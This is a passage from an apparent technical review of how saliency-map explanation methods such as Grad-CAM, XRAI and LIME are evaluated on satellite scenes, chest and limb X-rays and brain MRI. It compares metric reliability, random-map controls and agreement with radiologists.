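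1. Score the maps from several explanation methods on a set of images.
2. Make a minor change that leaves the predicted class the same, such as adding noise of at most 0.001 to the pixel values, or multiplying the network's weights by random factors very close to 1. Score the maps again. The scores should stay about the same, and the methods should keep their order.
3. Make a disruptive change that alters the predicted class, using much stronger noise. The scores should now be clearly different, and they should be worse.
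4. Repeat the changes several times and average the results of the four checks.

The final number, called meta-consistency, is

$$\text{MC} = \frac{1}{4}\Big[p_{\text{minor}} + (1 - p_{\text{disruptive}}) + r_{\text{minor}} + r_{\text{disruptive}}\Big]$$

Here $p$ is the average p-value of a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which gives a low value when two sets of paired scores differ systematically. $r_{\text{minor}}$ is the share of rankings that stay the same after a minor change, and $r_{\text{disruptive}}$ is the share of scores that get worse after a disruptive one. A perfect metric would get 1.

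However, a useless metric can still score well above 0. A metric that gave every map the same value would pass both checks on minor changes and fail both on disruptive ones, for a total of 0.5. A metric that returned random numbers for five methods would score about 0.43, because a fifth of the ranks would match by chance and the other three terms would average 0.5.

### Which metrics held up

Klotz and colleagues ran this procedure on 512 images from each dataset. The table gives the average over the three datasets and, for metrics that both studies tested, the results of Hedström and colleagues on ImageNet photographs. Relevance rank accuracy is top-$K$ intersection with $K$ set to the number of pixels in the mask. The faithfulness estimate is a correlation metric.

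| Metric | Quality it scores | Satellite scenes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Robustness | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Average sensitivity | Robustness | 0.68 | |
| Weight randomization, entropy version | Dependence on the model | 0.68 | |
| Entropy | Complexity | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Random logit | Dependence on the model | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| IROF | Faithfulness | 0.60 | |
| Gini index | Complexity | 0.57 | 0.64 |
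| Faithfulness estimate | Faithfulness | 0.56 | |
| Relevance rank accuracy | Localization | 0.52 | |
| Top-$K$ intersection | Localization | 0.51 | |

Top-$K$ intersection did barely better than a metric that always gives the same score, and on many of these scenes its own score hardly varies. When one class fills the image, the mask covers the whole image, so any map scores 1. The problem was worst on DeepGlobe, which has the fewest classes per image.

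Large masks are common in satellite scenes, but they cause the same problem on photographs. Hedström and colleagues found that localization metrics reacted weakly to disruptive changes on ImageNet and more strongly on a dataset of digits pasted onto small pictures, where the marked boxes were smaller.

Localization metrics have two further weaknesses in this field. First, classes often occur together, so a network may partly recognise ships by the sea around them, and a faithful map would then score lower for highlighting the water. Second, the *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026) notes that a label for a whole scene does not specify which regions distinguish it, so the masks that overlap metrics need are rarely available.

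Klotz and colleagues argue that the robustness metrics score highly because they have fewer limitations on satellite scenes. Hedström and colleagues offer a different explanation for a similar result on photographs. These metrics disturb each image at random many times, which may help them do well in a test that also relies on random disturbances.

The ImageNet column also shows that a metric's rating can change with the images. The Gini index scored higher than entropy on photographs but lower on satellite scenes. A pixel-by-pixel deletion metric scored 0.70 on ImageNet, tied with the original weight test for the highest score, while the segment-based IROF reached only 0.60 on satellite scenes. The two studies used different networks and explanation methods, so the images may not account for all of the change.

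Some faithfulness metrics did well on photographs, but a correlation metric did not. After minor changes on ImageNet, it kept the ranks of three explanation methods only about 34 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

On BigEarthNet, IROF scored 1.0 on the check of whether disruption changes its scores, but 0.01 on the check of whether disruption makes them worse. MetaQuantus subtracts the p-value from 1 in the first check, so the 1.0 should mean that the scores changed a great deal, and the 0.01 that they almost never got worse. Klotz and colleagues instead take the 1.0 to mean that the distribution of scores did not change. The scores may have improved because noise makes the network's prediction fragile, so it collapses as soon as a few segments are removed, and IROF gives a high score to any quick collapse.

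### The baseline value and the order of removal

IROF's rating also depends on its settings. Klotz and colleagues repeated the meta-evaluation on BigEarthNet with four combinations:

| What replaces the removed segments | Which segments go first | Meta-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value | Least important | 0.75 |
| Mean value | Most important | 0.64 |
| Black | Most important | 0.61 |
| Uniform random values | Most important | 0.58 |

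Removing the most important segments first gives better scores to maps of classes that cover little ground than to maps of classes that cover a lot, even if the maps are equally faithful. In a scene dominated by farmland, removing the 10 per cent of pixels that a map ranked highest left the farmland probability at 0.98. Removing half left it at 0.64, and removing 90 per cent still left it at 0.31. A pond in the corner of the same scene could vanish after the first few steps.

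If the least important segments are removed first instead, the class probability should stay high for as long as possible, so a good map of a small class ranks its few pixels to be removed last. With the mean as the fill, this change alone raised the rating by 0.11, more than the 0.06 difference between the best and worst fills. Klotz and colleagues recommend the combination that scored 0.75. They did not test black or random fills in the reverse order, so it is unclear whether a good removal order would make up for a bad fill.

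### The case for Grad-CAM

Klotz and colleagues then scored the five explanation methods and a random-map control on 1,024 test images from each dataset. They rescaled the scores so that higher is always better, even for metrics such as average sensitivity, where a lower raw value is better. The table shows their results averaged over the three datasets.

| Metric | Grad-CAM | DeepLIFT | Occlusion | LRP | LIME | Random map |
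|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| IROF | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Average sensitivity | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Top-$K$ intersection | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
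| Gini index | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Entropy | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Random logit | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Weight randomization | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

They recommend Grad-CAM as a general starting point. It has the highest average score over all ten metrics, at 0.65, followed by DeepLIFT at 0.58 and Occlusion at 0.57. It was also the fastest of the five methods on DeepGlobe, averaging 0.12 seconds. DeepLIFT averaged 0.26 seconds, LRP 0.38, Occlusion 2.04 and LIME 28.63, about 240 times as long as Grad-CAM.

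Grad-CAM's lead shrinks when only the more reliable metrics count. Klotz and colleagues also averaged just five metrics, taking the one with the best meta-consistency from each category. Calculated from the scores in the table, this average is 0.64 for Grad-CAM and 0.62 for DeepLIFT, though DeepLIFT scores higher on DeepGlobe. Grad-CAM's remaining lead comes from entropy, which gives concentrated maps better scores. Without entropy, DeepLIFT averages 0.67 and Grad-CAM 0.65. Entropy is a complexity metric, and Klotz and colleagues advise caution with such metrics on satellite scenes.

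The comparison also puts DeepLIFT and Occlusion at a disadvantage. Both ran with a baseline value of zero, which Klotz and colleagues call unsuitable for multispectral images, while Grad-CAM needs no baseline. They reasonably chose standard settings to test the methods as researchers commonly use them, but the results do not show how Occlusion would do with a more suitable value.

The scores also don't test the weakness that the study's own analysis identified. The masks in these datasets mark types of land cover, so a map can score well by highlighting the right region. None of the ten metrics measures whether a map separates several objects of the same class. The analysis is therefore more useful than the average scores to someone who needs to see which of five airplanes influenced a prediction.

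### The random map comes second

A map of random numbers contains no information about the network, so a valid metric should rank it last. The random logit metric ranked it first on all three datasets, with scores of 0.96 to 0.98. This metric gives high scores to maps that differ from class to class, and freshly drawn random numbers always differ. Binder and colleagues had found the same flaw in the weight test on photographs.

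The random map also beat every method on average sensitivity on DeepGlobe and Five Billion Pixels. Klotz and colleagues explain that maps drawn from one distribution are relatively stable on average over many samples. But each new random map is completely different from the last, so the high score does not mean that a user would see the same explanation twice. Even on the local Lipschitz estimate, the metric with the best meta-consistency, the random map scored better than LIME on all three datasets and better than Occlusion on DeepGlobe.

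Klotz and colleagues recommend robustness and randomization metrics because these proved the most reliable. Averaged over the four metrics of these two kinds, Grad-CAM scores highest (0.77) and the random map second (0.67), ahead of Occlusion, DeepLIFT, LRP and LIME. But the random map came last on every dataset under the faithfulness estimate, IROF and relevance rank accuracy, although two of these three metrics were near the bottom of the meta-evaluation. It also came last on the Gini index and entropy, but it would for any network, because random values are spread over the whole image.

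The two most consistent robustness metrics give conflicting rankings. On all three datasets, DeepLIFT came first on the local Lipschitz estimate and last on average sensitivity. The first metric takes the worst change in the map, and the second takes the average.

Meta-consistency therefore cannot establish that a metric measures what it should. Both research groups say explicitly that a metric can be reliable without being valid, but their recommendations should give that warning more weight. A better rule would require both high meta-consistency and a low score for the random map. Of the ten metrics, IROF with the mean fill and the reverse removal order looks the most promising by that rule, but Klotz and colleagues do not report how the random map scores with those settings.

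Grad-CAM's localization score, measured by top-$K$ intersection, was much higher on DeepGlobe (0.74) than on BigEarthNet (0.50) or Five Billion Pixels (0.48). But the random control map also scored higher on DeepGlobe (0.59) than on the other two (0.47 and 0.45). Much of the difference between datasets therefore reflects mask size, and Grad-CAM was only 0.03 above chance on BigEarthNet and Five Billion Pixels.

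### Other studies, other winners

An earlier comparison by Kakogeorgiou and Karantzalos instead favoured Occlusion, Grad-CAM and LIME on BigEarthNet and another multi-label dataset, SEN12MS, although they noted that none of the three gives a high-resolution map and that Occlusion and LIME are slow. LIME scored poorly in the newer study, perhaps partly because of the choice of metrics. Mohan and Peeples (2023) write in *Quantitative Analysis of Primary Attribution Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods for Remote Sensing* that the earlier comparison covered only robustness and complexity.

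Mohan and Peeples themselves scored five methods in six categories and found a different winner on each dataset:

| Dataset | Type of image | Images scored | Best average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Merced | Colour | 210 | Occlusion |
| EuroSAT | Multispectral | 100 | GradientSHAP |
| MSTAR | Radar images of single targets | 40 | HiResCAM |

GradientSHAP is similar to Integrated Gradients but uses many randomly chosen baselines. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies each cell of a feature map by its own gradient, which avoids the averaging that makes Grad-CAM merge objects. Mohan and Peeples suggest that HiResCAM suited MSTAR because each image has one target in the centre.

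These rankings rest on small differences. On UC Merced, Occlusion had the best faithfulness score, at only 0.056, and the other four methods scored between 0.020 and 0.031. All five scores show almost no correlation with the network's behaviour. The localization scores are also hard to interpret. The datasets had no masks, so Mohan and Peeples made them by applying Otsu's threshold to each band and multiplying the results. These masks pick out pixels that are bright in every band, which may not be the ones that show a runway or a river.

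The results conflict most on robustness. Grad-CAM had the highest average sensitivity score of the five methods on BigEarthNet and Five Billion Pixels, but Su and colleagues found it the least stable of eight methods on radar images. They attribute this to Grad-CAM highlighting too many details, which is surprising because its maps are usually coarse. Radar speckle could explain this result, but so could the scoring, because they don't describe putting the different methods' maps on a common scale. Rescaling the maps and scoring them with the same metric on both kinds of image would distinguish between these explanations.

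Newer variants of Grad-CAM further complicate its recommendation. Score-CAM masks the image with each feature map and uses the resulting class score, instead of the gradient, to weight that map. It beat Grad-CAM on average over three metrics, including infidelity, on UC Merced and EuroSAT scenes. In *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI in Semantic Segmentation*, Hammoud, Gizzini and Ghandour compared both methods with four others on aerial images, using a network that outlines buildings instead of labelling whole scenes. They selected the part of each map above a threshold of 0.4, then removed either that area or everything else from the image.

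| Image given to the network | Building pixels found | Other pixels wrongly marked as building |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 94% | 1% |
| Without the area Grad-CAM highlighted | 86% | 1% |
| Without the area Score-CAM highlighted | 49% | 2% |
| Only the area Grad-CAM highlighted | 55% | 73% |
| Only the area Score-CAM highlighted | 75% | 46% |

Hammoud and colleagues conclude that Score-CAM finds the important pixels more reliably. But its maps may have covered more of the image at that threshold, which would also make removing the highlighted pixels more harmful and keeping them more helpful. A comparison with random maps of the same area would have settled the question. The last column shows how unnatural the masked images were for the network. Given only the area that Grad-CAM highlighted, the network marked nearly three quarters of the non-building pixels as buildings. Black rectangles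 had a similar effect on the farmland classifier, so the problem is not limited to one task.

### Which band mattered, and where

All these scores use a single attribution value for each pixel. Klotz and colleagues added up each pixel's attributions over the spectral bands, as most researchers do, so their tables cannot show whether a method found the right band. The band can matter as much as the location, for example when near-infrared light distinguishes healthy plants from burnt ground.

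*Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) proposes scores for each combination of position and band. A common shortcut is to combine one heat map with one list of band importances for the whole image. Suppose that a network uses near-infrared light only in the left half of a scene and red light only in the right half:

| | Near-infrared | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Left half | 1 | 0 |
| Right half | 0 | 1 |

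Adding up the rows gives both halves the same importance, and adding up the columns does the same for both bands. Multiplying these totals gives all four combinations of half and band equal importance, including the two that the network never used.

The paper tests the idea on a network that outlines burn scars, using deletion and insertion curves over positions and bands together. It also compresses each method's scores into the best single heat map and band list to see how the curves change. The spectral hit rate measures whether a method picks out the bands an expert would expect. It measures only plausibility, because the network may have learned to detect burn scars from other bands.

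## X-rays: do saliency maps find the disease?

In medicine, people often use saliency maps to locate disease. Heat maps and similar attributions are also the most common type of explanation in clinical research. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found them in 37 studies, or 72.5 per cent of those it covered. Radiologists can outline a collapsed lung or a patch of pneumonia, and researchers can compare that outline with a saliency map.

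### Eight methods and two chest diseases

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight saliency methods on two public collections of chest X-rays. The methods were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, XRAI, guided backpropagation, and guided Grad-CAM (the product of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM). One collection has 10,675 images, with exact outlines of any pneumothorax, a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall. The other has 14,863 images, with boxes around any pneumonia.

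For each disease, they fine-tuned an Inception v3 network pretrained on ImageNet photographs. Both networks classified well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.889 for pneumothorax and 0.936 for pneumonia. This area is the chance that a random X-ray with the disease scores higher than a random one without it.

Arun and colleagues asked four things of each method: whether its maps locate the disease, whether they change when the network's weights are scrambled, whether they are repeatable, and whether they are reproducible. They scored location with precision and recall. If $M_\tau$ is the set of pixels above a threshold $\tau$ and $G$ is the radiologists' mask, then

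$$\text{precision} = \frac{|M_\tau \cap G|}{|M_\tau|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|M_\tau \cap G|}{|G|}$$

The score is the area under the curve traced by lowering the threshold from the map's highest value to its lowest, so no one has to pick a single threshold. However, the score expected by chance is roughly the share of the image inside the mask, so it is higher for larger targets.

| What produced the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
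|---|---|---|
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients (worst method) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of all training and validation masks | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| XRAI (best method) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average mask is the same picture for every patient and contains no information about the individual X-ray or the network. It scores well because chest X-rays are all framed the same way and disease tends to appear in the same places, much as pointing at the centre works on photographs. It beat every method except XRAI for pneumonia. For pneumothorax, it beat four methods and showed no statistically significant difference from three others.

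All the methods seem to do better on pneumonia than on pneumothorax, but so does the average mask, partly because the boxes that mark pneumonia are larger and simpler than the exact outlines that mark pneumothorax. XRAI's score was 58 per cent above the average mask's for pneumothorax and only 12 per cent above it for pneumonia. Its scores also varied widely between patients, and for pneumothorax the standard deviation was 0.240, larger than the mean.

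The comparison in the bottom row is weak evidence about whether the saliency maps are at fault, because the networks had different training data. U-Net, which labels every pixel, and RetinaNet, which draws boxes, learned from the radiologists' markings, while the classifiers were trained only on a yes or no for each image. The comparison does support the advice from Arun and colleagues to train a network to locate the disease if the user wants its location. U-Net and RetinaNet also scored slightly higher on classification than the two classifiers, at 0.893 and 0.949 respectively.

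### A pass mark for the randomization test

For the second criterion, Arun and colleagues scrambled the Inception network from the top layer down, as Adebayo and colleagues had done on photographs, and used SSIM to measure the similarity of the maps. They added a pass mark for each method, which was the average similarity of 50 random pairs of maps from the trained network. A method passes if scrambling the whole network changes its map at least as much as switching to another X-ray would.

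| Method | Pneumothorax: SSIM after scrambling | Pass mark | Pneumonia: SSIM after scrambling | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.250 (fail) | 0.239 | 0.173 (pass) | 0.200 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 (fail) | 0.314 | 0.253 (pass) | 0.315 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.306 (fail) | 0.239 | 0.230 (fail) | 0.212 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 0.567 (fail) | 0.501 | 0.324 (pass) | 0.600 |
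| Grad-CAM | 0.430 (pass) | 0.435 | 0.369 (pass) | 0.542 |
| XRAI | 0.814 (fail) | 0.631 | 0.723 (fail) | 0.646 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 (pass) | 0.359 | 0.234 (pass) | 0.299 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 (pass) | 0.627 | 0.494 (pass) | 0.564 |

Some of these verdicts could easily have gone the other way. On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM passed by 0.005 (standard deviation 0.106) and the plain gradient failed by 0.011 (standard deviation 0.046). The plain gradient failed even though its maps changed more than Grad-CAM's. Its maps of different patients are less alike to begin with, so they have to change more to pass.

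Guided backpropagation passed on both diseases, although Adebayo and colleagues had found that its maps of photographs hardly changed. The pass mark partly explains the difference. The photograph study had no numerical pass mark and relied on visual inspection and similarity curves. In the X-ray study, guided backpropagation failed for pneumothorax at every stage until the bottom layer was scrambled too, and then passed by only 0.004.

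The order of the raw scores also differed between the two studies, which a pass mark cannot explain. After scrambling, guided backpropagation had one of the highest SSIM scores on photographs but the third lowest of eight methods on both sets of chest X-rays. The treatment of signs is not the reason, because both studies kept the signs when calculating SSIM. The two teams are also unlikely to have understood the test differently, since Adebayo co-authored the X-ray study and helped build its randomization code. The remaining possible causes are the images, the fine-tuned networks and the details of processing the maps. The use of X-rays cannot be the whole explanation, because in the earlier study guided backpropagation produced indistinguishable maps of a child's hand from a trained and a random network.

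XRAI, by contrast, located disease best but failed the randomization test on both diseases. The network's weights must still affect its maps, because Arun and colleagues found that XRAI located both diseases significantly better with the trained network than with the scrambled one. They nevertheless interpret the failure as invariance to what the network has learned. A more likely explanation is that XRAI first cuts the X-ray into regions whose outlines depend only on the image. Those outlines stay in place after scrambling and keep the SSIM high, even if the regions' importance has changed.

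On pneumonia, guided backpropagation's map changed enough to pass the weight-randomization test, but it located the disease no better with trained weights than with random ones. SmoothGrad and its Integrated Gradients version also passed, but located the disease significantly better with random weights.

For the last two criteria, Arun and colleagues compared maps from two separately trained Inception networks (repeatability) and from an Inception and a DenseNet (reproducibility). XRAI was again the most stable, probably also because of its fixed regions. Its average SSIM for repeatability was 0.643 on pneumothorax and 0.836 on pneumonia, compared with 0.176 and 0.270 for SmoothGrad. The outputs of two U-Nets had an SSIM of 0.976, but those outputs are mostly blank, and SSIM counts shared blank areas as similar. Arun and colleagues set the minimum standard at 0.5 because it is the midpoint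 of the scale, which is a weak reason to call a method unreliable at 0.48 and acceptable at 0.52.

### Seven methods against radiologists

Saliency maps can be compared with a network trained on outlines or with a second radiologist. Researchers at Stanford University used the second comparison in a 2022 project called CheXlocalize, which covers ten findings on chest X-rays, from an enlarged heart to tubes and pacemakers. Two radiologists outlined the findings on a test set of 668 X-rays. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings independently, to show how closely experts agree.

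The Stanford team tested Grad-CAM, two of its variants (Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM), Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP and Occlusion. They turned each heat map into an outline with Otsu's threshold and measured its overlap (IoU) with the reference. They also recorded the pointing-game hit rate, which uses only a map's highest pixel. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best, so they compared that combination with the three radiologists.

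| Grad-CAM compared with radiologists | Overlap | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall over ten findings | 24.0% | 29.4% |
| Shortfall on lung lesions (the largest) | 76.2% | 65.9% |
| Findings on which it was significantly worse | 5 | 7 |
| Findings on which it was significantly better | 2 | 0 |

Grad-CAM beat the radiologists on two findings, atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid). On consolidation, its overlap score was more than double theirs. It had no such advantage on hit rate, which suggests that the radiologists agreed on where the problem was but drew its blurred edges differently. The radiologists' best average overlap, for an enlarged heart, was only 0.720. A map's overlap score therefore needs a human score for comparison, as well as a random-map control.

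Small, long and irregular findings were the hardest for Grad-CAM to locate. The Stanford team scaled size, elongation and irregularity from 0 to 1 and fitted a separate line relating each to overlap. Grad-CAM's predicted overlap was 0.566 higher for the largest findings than for the smallest, 0.425 lower for the most elongated than for the least, and 0.256 lower for the least rectangular than for the most. The radiologists' lead in overlap also depended on these three properties.

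Grad-CAM's coarse grid, again 14 by 14 cells, explains at least some of this. If a tube is a fifth as wide as a cell and runs straight down one column, a map that highlighted exactly the cells containing the tube would have an overlap of 0.2. Grad-CAM's actual overlap for tubes and other devices was 0.163, although the network detected them almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969. The coarse grid also lowers the hit rate, which was 0.355, because the brightest point of the right cell can easily miss a thin tube.

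The Stanford team also found that Grad-CAM's overlap rose with the network's confidence, and they suggest that the maps may be safer to use when the network is confident, but the evidence for this is thin. The rank correlation over all ten findings was 0.285, and the highest figure, 0.734 for pneumothorax, rests on 11 positive examples. The method also produces part of the correlation, because the researchers blanked the map whenever the predicted probability was below a cut-off, which gave every missed finding both low confidence and zero overlap. When they looked only at correctly detected findings and scored the maps by hit rate, confidence was related to success for four of the ten findings.

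### Moving the prediction without moving the map

A radiologist might also use a map as a warning that something is wrong with a prediction. That only works if the map changes when the prediction does. *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 191,229 chest X-rays and 7,022 brain MRI images.

They altered images very slightly in two ways. One kind of alteration was meant to change the prediction, to see whether the map followed. The other was meant to change the map, to see whether it could move while the prediction stood still. Zhang and colleagues then calculated the prediction-saliency correlation:

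$$\text{PSC} = \text{corr}\big(D(p, p'),\; D(\Phi, \Phi')\big)$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are the predictions before and after the alteration, $\Phi$ and $\Phi'$ are the maps, and $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. A value of 1 would mean that the map and the prediction always change in step.

For seven methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and XRAI, the highest correlation on chest X-rays was 0.25 under the first kind of alteration and 0.12 under the second. On the networks the researchers had trained themselves, the first kind lowered the area under the ROC curve from 0.83–0.93 to 0.12 or less, so the networks usually ranked healthy patients above sick ones. The average SSIM between the maps and the originals was still at least 0.74.

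Without access to its internal workings, Zhang and colleagues also tested a commercial vendor's research prototype. Their alterations cut its area under the ROC curve by 8.6 per cent but did not affect its saliency map. Two radiologists who looked at 270 pairs of chest X-rays identified the altered images less than 44.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing if their task was to pick one image from each pair.

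These results show that a steady map is no guarantee of a steady prediction. They don't show that the maps are wrong. For a small alteration $\delta$, the score and its gradient change by approximately

$$S(x+\delta) - S(x) \approx \delta^\top \nabla S(x), \qquad \nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H(x)\,\delta$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the score. The first change can be large while the second is close to zero. In a linear model, $H$ is exactly zero and the plain gradient map is the same for every image, so one can push the prediction from "healthy" to "diseased" without moving the map at all. The map is still a correct account of how the model responds to each pixel. It just isn't an account of why this patient got this answer, which is what most people take it to be.

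The alterations were also deliberately designed to change the score as much as possible and the map as little as possible. Random scanner noise is unlikely to have that effect, so a PSC of 0.25 is closer to a worst case than to what a hospital would see in ordinary use. The result is more worrying for someone who wants the maps to protect against tampering.

### Limb X-rays

Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, repeated the four-part test on another part of the body. They applied six of the eight methods to X-rays of arms, from shoulder to hand, showing fractures, arthritis and metal implants. Three specialist radiologists agreed on boxes around the abnormalities. This time, the study judged the methods against the average radiologist on the first three criteria.

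| Criterion | Worst method | Best method | Average radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localization (precision-recall area) | 0.438 (SmoothGrad) | 0.590 (XRAI) | 0.816 |
| Repeatability (overlap) | 0.427 (SmoothGrad) | 0.551 (Integrated Gradients) | 0.613 |
| Reproducibility (overlap) | 0.250 (SmoothGrad) | 0.502 (XRAI) | 0.613 |

Again no method met all four criteria, and XRAI again located abnormalities best. However, the maps look much less erratic when compared with radiologists. Boxes drawn by different radiologists overlapped by only 0.613, and Integrated Gradients was not far behind at 0.551. For pneumothorax, no map came near the 0.976 of a retrained U-Net.

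The randomization results on chest X-rays did not carry over to limb X-rays. XRAI, which had failed on both chest diseases, passed on limbs, as did Integrated Gradients. Only the smoothed version of Integrated Gradients failed. Grad-CAM was the only one of the six methods to pass on all three sets of X-rays, and it barely passed on pneumothorax. Treating any single result of this test as a property of a method would be rash.

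None of these four studies tested LIME, but *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* showed LIME and Grad-CAM explanations of chest X-rays and CT scans to 26 medical experts. Most preferred Grad-CAM, and they were neutral on whether either method increased their trust in the AI. Preferences like these measure plausibility, so they don't show which method locates disease better.

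### Does a map in the wrong place mean a wrong explanation?

It is tempting to conclude from the localization scores that saliency maps explain X-ray classifiers badly. As with any expert mask, that assumes that the classifier relies on the marked object. A network can learn to recognise pneumothorax from the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it, and Arun and colleagues point out that much of the tube may lie outside the marked area. The possible outcomes are then:

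| | Faithful method | Unfaithful method |
|---|---|---|
| Network uses the disease | Map on the disease | Map could be anywhere |
| Network uses the chest tube | Map on the tube | Map could be anywhere, including on the disease |

A saliency map that highlights the tube gets a poor localization score whether or not the classifier relied on the tube. If the classifier did rely on it, the map is very useful to a radiologist because it shows that the classifier would miss untreated patients. The Stanford team makes the same point about its own results and says it cannot tell whether the networks or the saliency methods caused the poor scores.

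This is a realistic possibility. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, maps of correct predictions highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, but also monitor wires, breathing tubes and writing on the image. Some cues have no specific location. Arun and colleagues mention that an X-ray from a portable machine suggests the patient is already in hospital and so perhaps more likely to have pneumonia. If a network relies on the overall look of such images, there is no correct region to highlight, as with Ribeiro and colleagues' sepia photographs.

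Even a network that relies on the disease may use only part of it. Suppose a pneumothorax covers 2 per cent of an X-ray and the network uses only a tenth of that area, such as the thin line at the edge of the collapsed lung. A perfectly faithful map would rank that tenth first. If the remaining pixels followed in random order, the area under the map's precision-recall curve would be about 0.13, below the average mask's 0.142.

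The average mask also shows that good localization does not imply good explanation. It beat most of the methods at finding disease, but it cannot explain any network because it doesn't depend on one. Researchers still infer one from the other. *Explainable Two-Stage Xception-Swin Transformer Learning for Body-Part-Aware Fracture Detection in Musculoskeletal X-Rays* found that Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and occlusion maps agreed on anatomically sensible regions, and took this to confirm that its network had learned the signs of fractures and not shortcuts. Agreement with occlusion is some evidence that those regions affect the prediction. But a plaster cast or a metal plate sits in the same place as the fracture, so the maps would agree just as well if the network relied on one of those instead. *An Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Musculoskeletal Abnormality Detection* (2026) is more careful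 with similar maps of limb X-rays, warning that the highlighted areas may reflect normal anatomy or image artefacts, and that the boxes it draws around them are not validated locations of disease.

Localization scores are still good evidence of whether a heat map can help a radiologist find a lesion. The chest studies show that the maps often miss, particularly when the lesion is small, and for this use it doesn't matter why. Poor localization is most likely to mean that the map also explains the network badly when the label is a device, such as a tube or pacemaker. A network that detects devices almost perfectly is probably using the devices themselves, although signs of a very ill patient could contribute.

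For diseases, researchers have to test the network separately before concluding that the map is wrong. They can cover the lesion and the chest tube one at a time, with a fill that looks like ordinary tissue, and see which lowers the network's score. If only covering the tube does, a map that highlights the tube correctly shows what the network used, even if it doesn't overlap with the radiologists' outline.

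## Brain scans: methods tested against a known answer

When a saliency map misses the disease on an X-ray, the map may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the network relies on other parts of the image. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, tried to remove this ambiguity with prediction tasks that a network can solve only by using a particular part of the brain. They used MRI scans of about 45,000 people from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. SmoothGrad nearly always found the right region, while Grad-CAM often missed it and standard versions of LRP highlighted unrelated regions, but this ranking was reversed on photographs.

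Tests against a known answer are rare in brain research. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* reviews 75 studies, of which 26 did not validate their explanations and 31 did so only qualitatively, often by comparing the highlighted regions with earlier reports. Grad-CAM and LRP are the two most common methods in the field, according to two surveys that Siegel and colleagues consulted.

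### A measurement that depends on one region

The UK Biobank supplies measurements computed from each scan, such as the volume of the hippocampus or the thickness of a fold of the cortex. These measurements vary together because of head size, ageing and differences between scanners. A network trained to predict the volume of the hippocampus could therefore estimate it from the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces deep in the brain. A faithful map would then highlight the ventricles, and a test that checked whether it highlighted the hippocampus would wrongly fail it.

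Siegel and colleagues therefore changed the measurement and left the scans alone:

1. Start with 99 measurements of structures below the cortex, or 444 of the cortex, and leave out any that concern the target region.
2. Use principal component analysis to summarise the rest as patterns shared across the brain.
3. Predict the target measurement from these patterns by linear regression, and keep only the part that the regression fails to predict.

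If $y$ is the original measurement, $z_k$ a person's score on pattern $k$, and $b_k$ the fitted coefficients, the corrected measurement is

$$y_{\text{corrected}} = y - \Big(b_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} b_k z_k\Big)$$

For example, if a person's hippocampus has a volume of 4.0 cubic centimetres and the patterns predict 3.7, the network has to predict the remaining 0.3. The researchers chose the number of patterns, $K$, by eye, looking for the value at which the corrected measurement correlated with the scan mainly inside the target region. $K$ ranged from 15 for the volume of the brain stem to 425 for the surface area of the gyrus rectus, a fold at the front of the brain.

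To check the result, they blanked out the target region in every scan and trained new networks on the blanked scans. Ordinary deletion tests show a network unfamiliar images, and retraining avoids this problem. The table gives R², the share of the variation between people that a network predicts, for seven of the ten targets. The last column shows how many of the voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that correlated significantly with the corrected measurement were in or near the target region.

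| Corrected measurement | R², whole scan | R², region blanked | Correlated voxels in or near the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caudate volume | 0.88 | 0.03 | 99% |
| Pallidum intensity | 0.74 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Hippocampus volume | 0.72 | 0.04 | 90% |
| Gyrus rectus area | 0.41 | 0.00 | 97% |
| Postcentral gyrus thickness | 0.51 | 0.00 | 60% |
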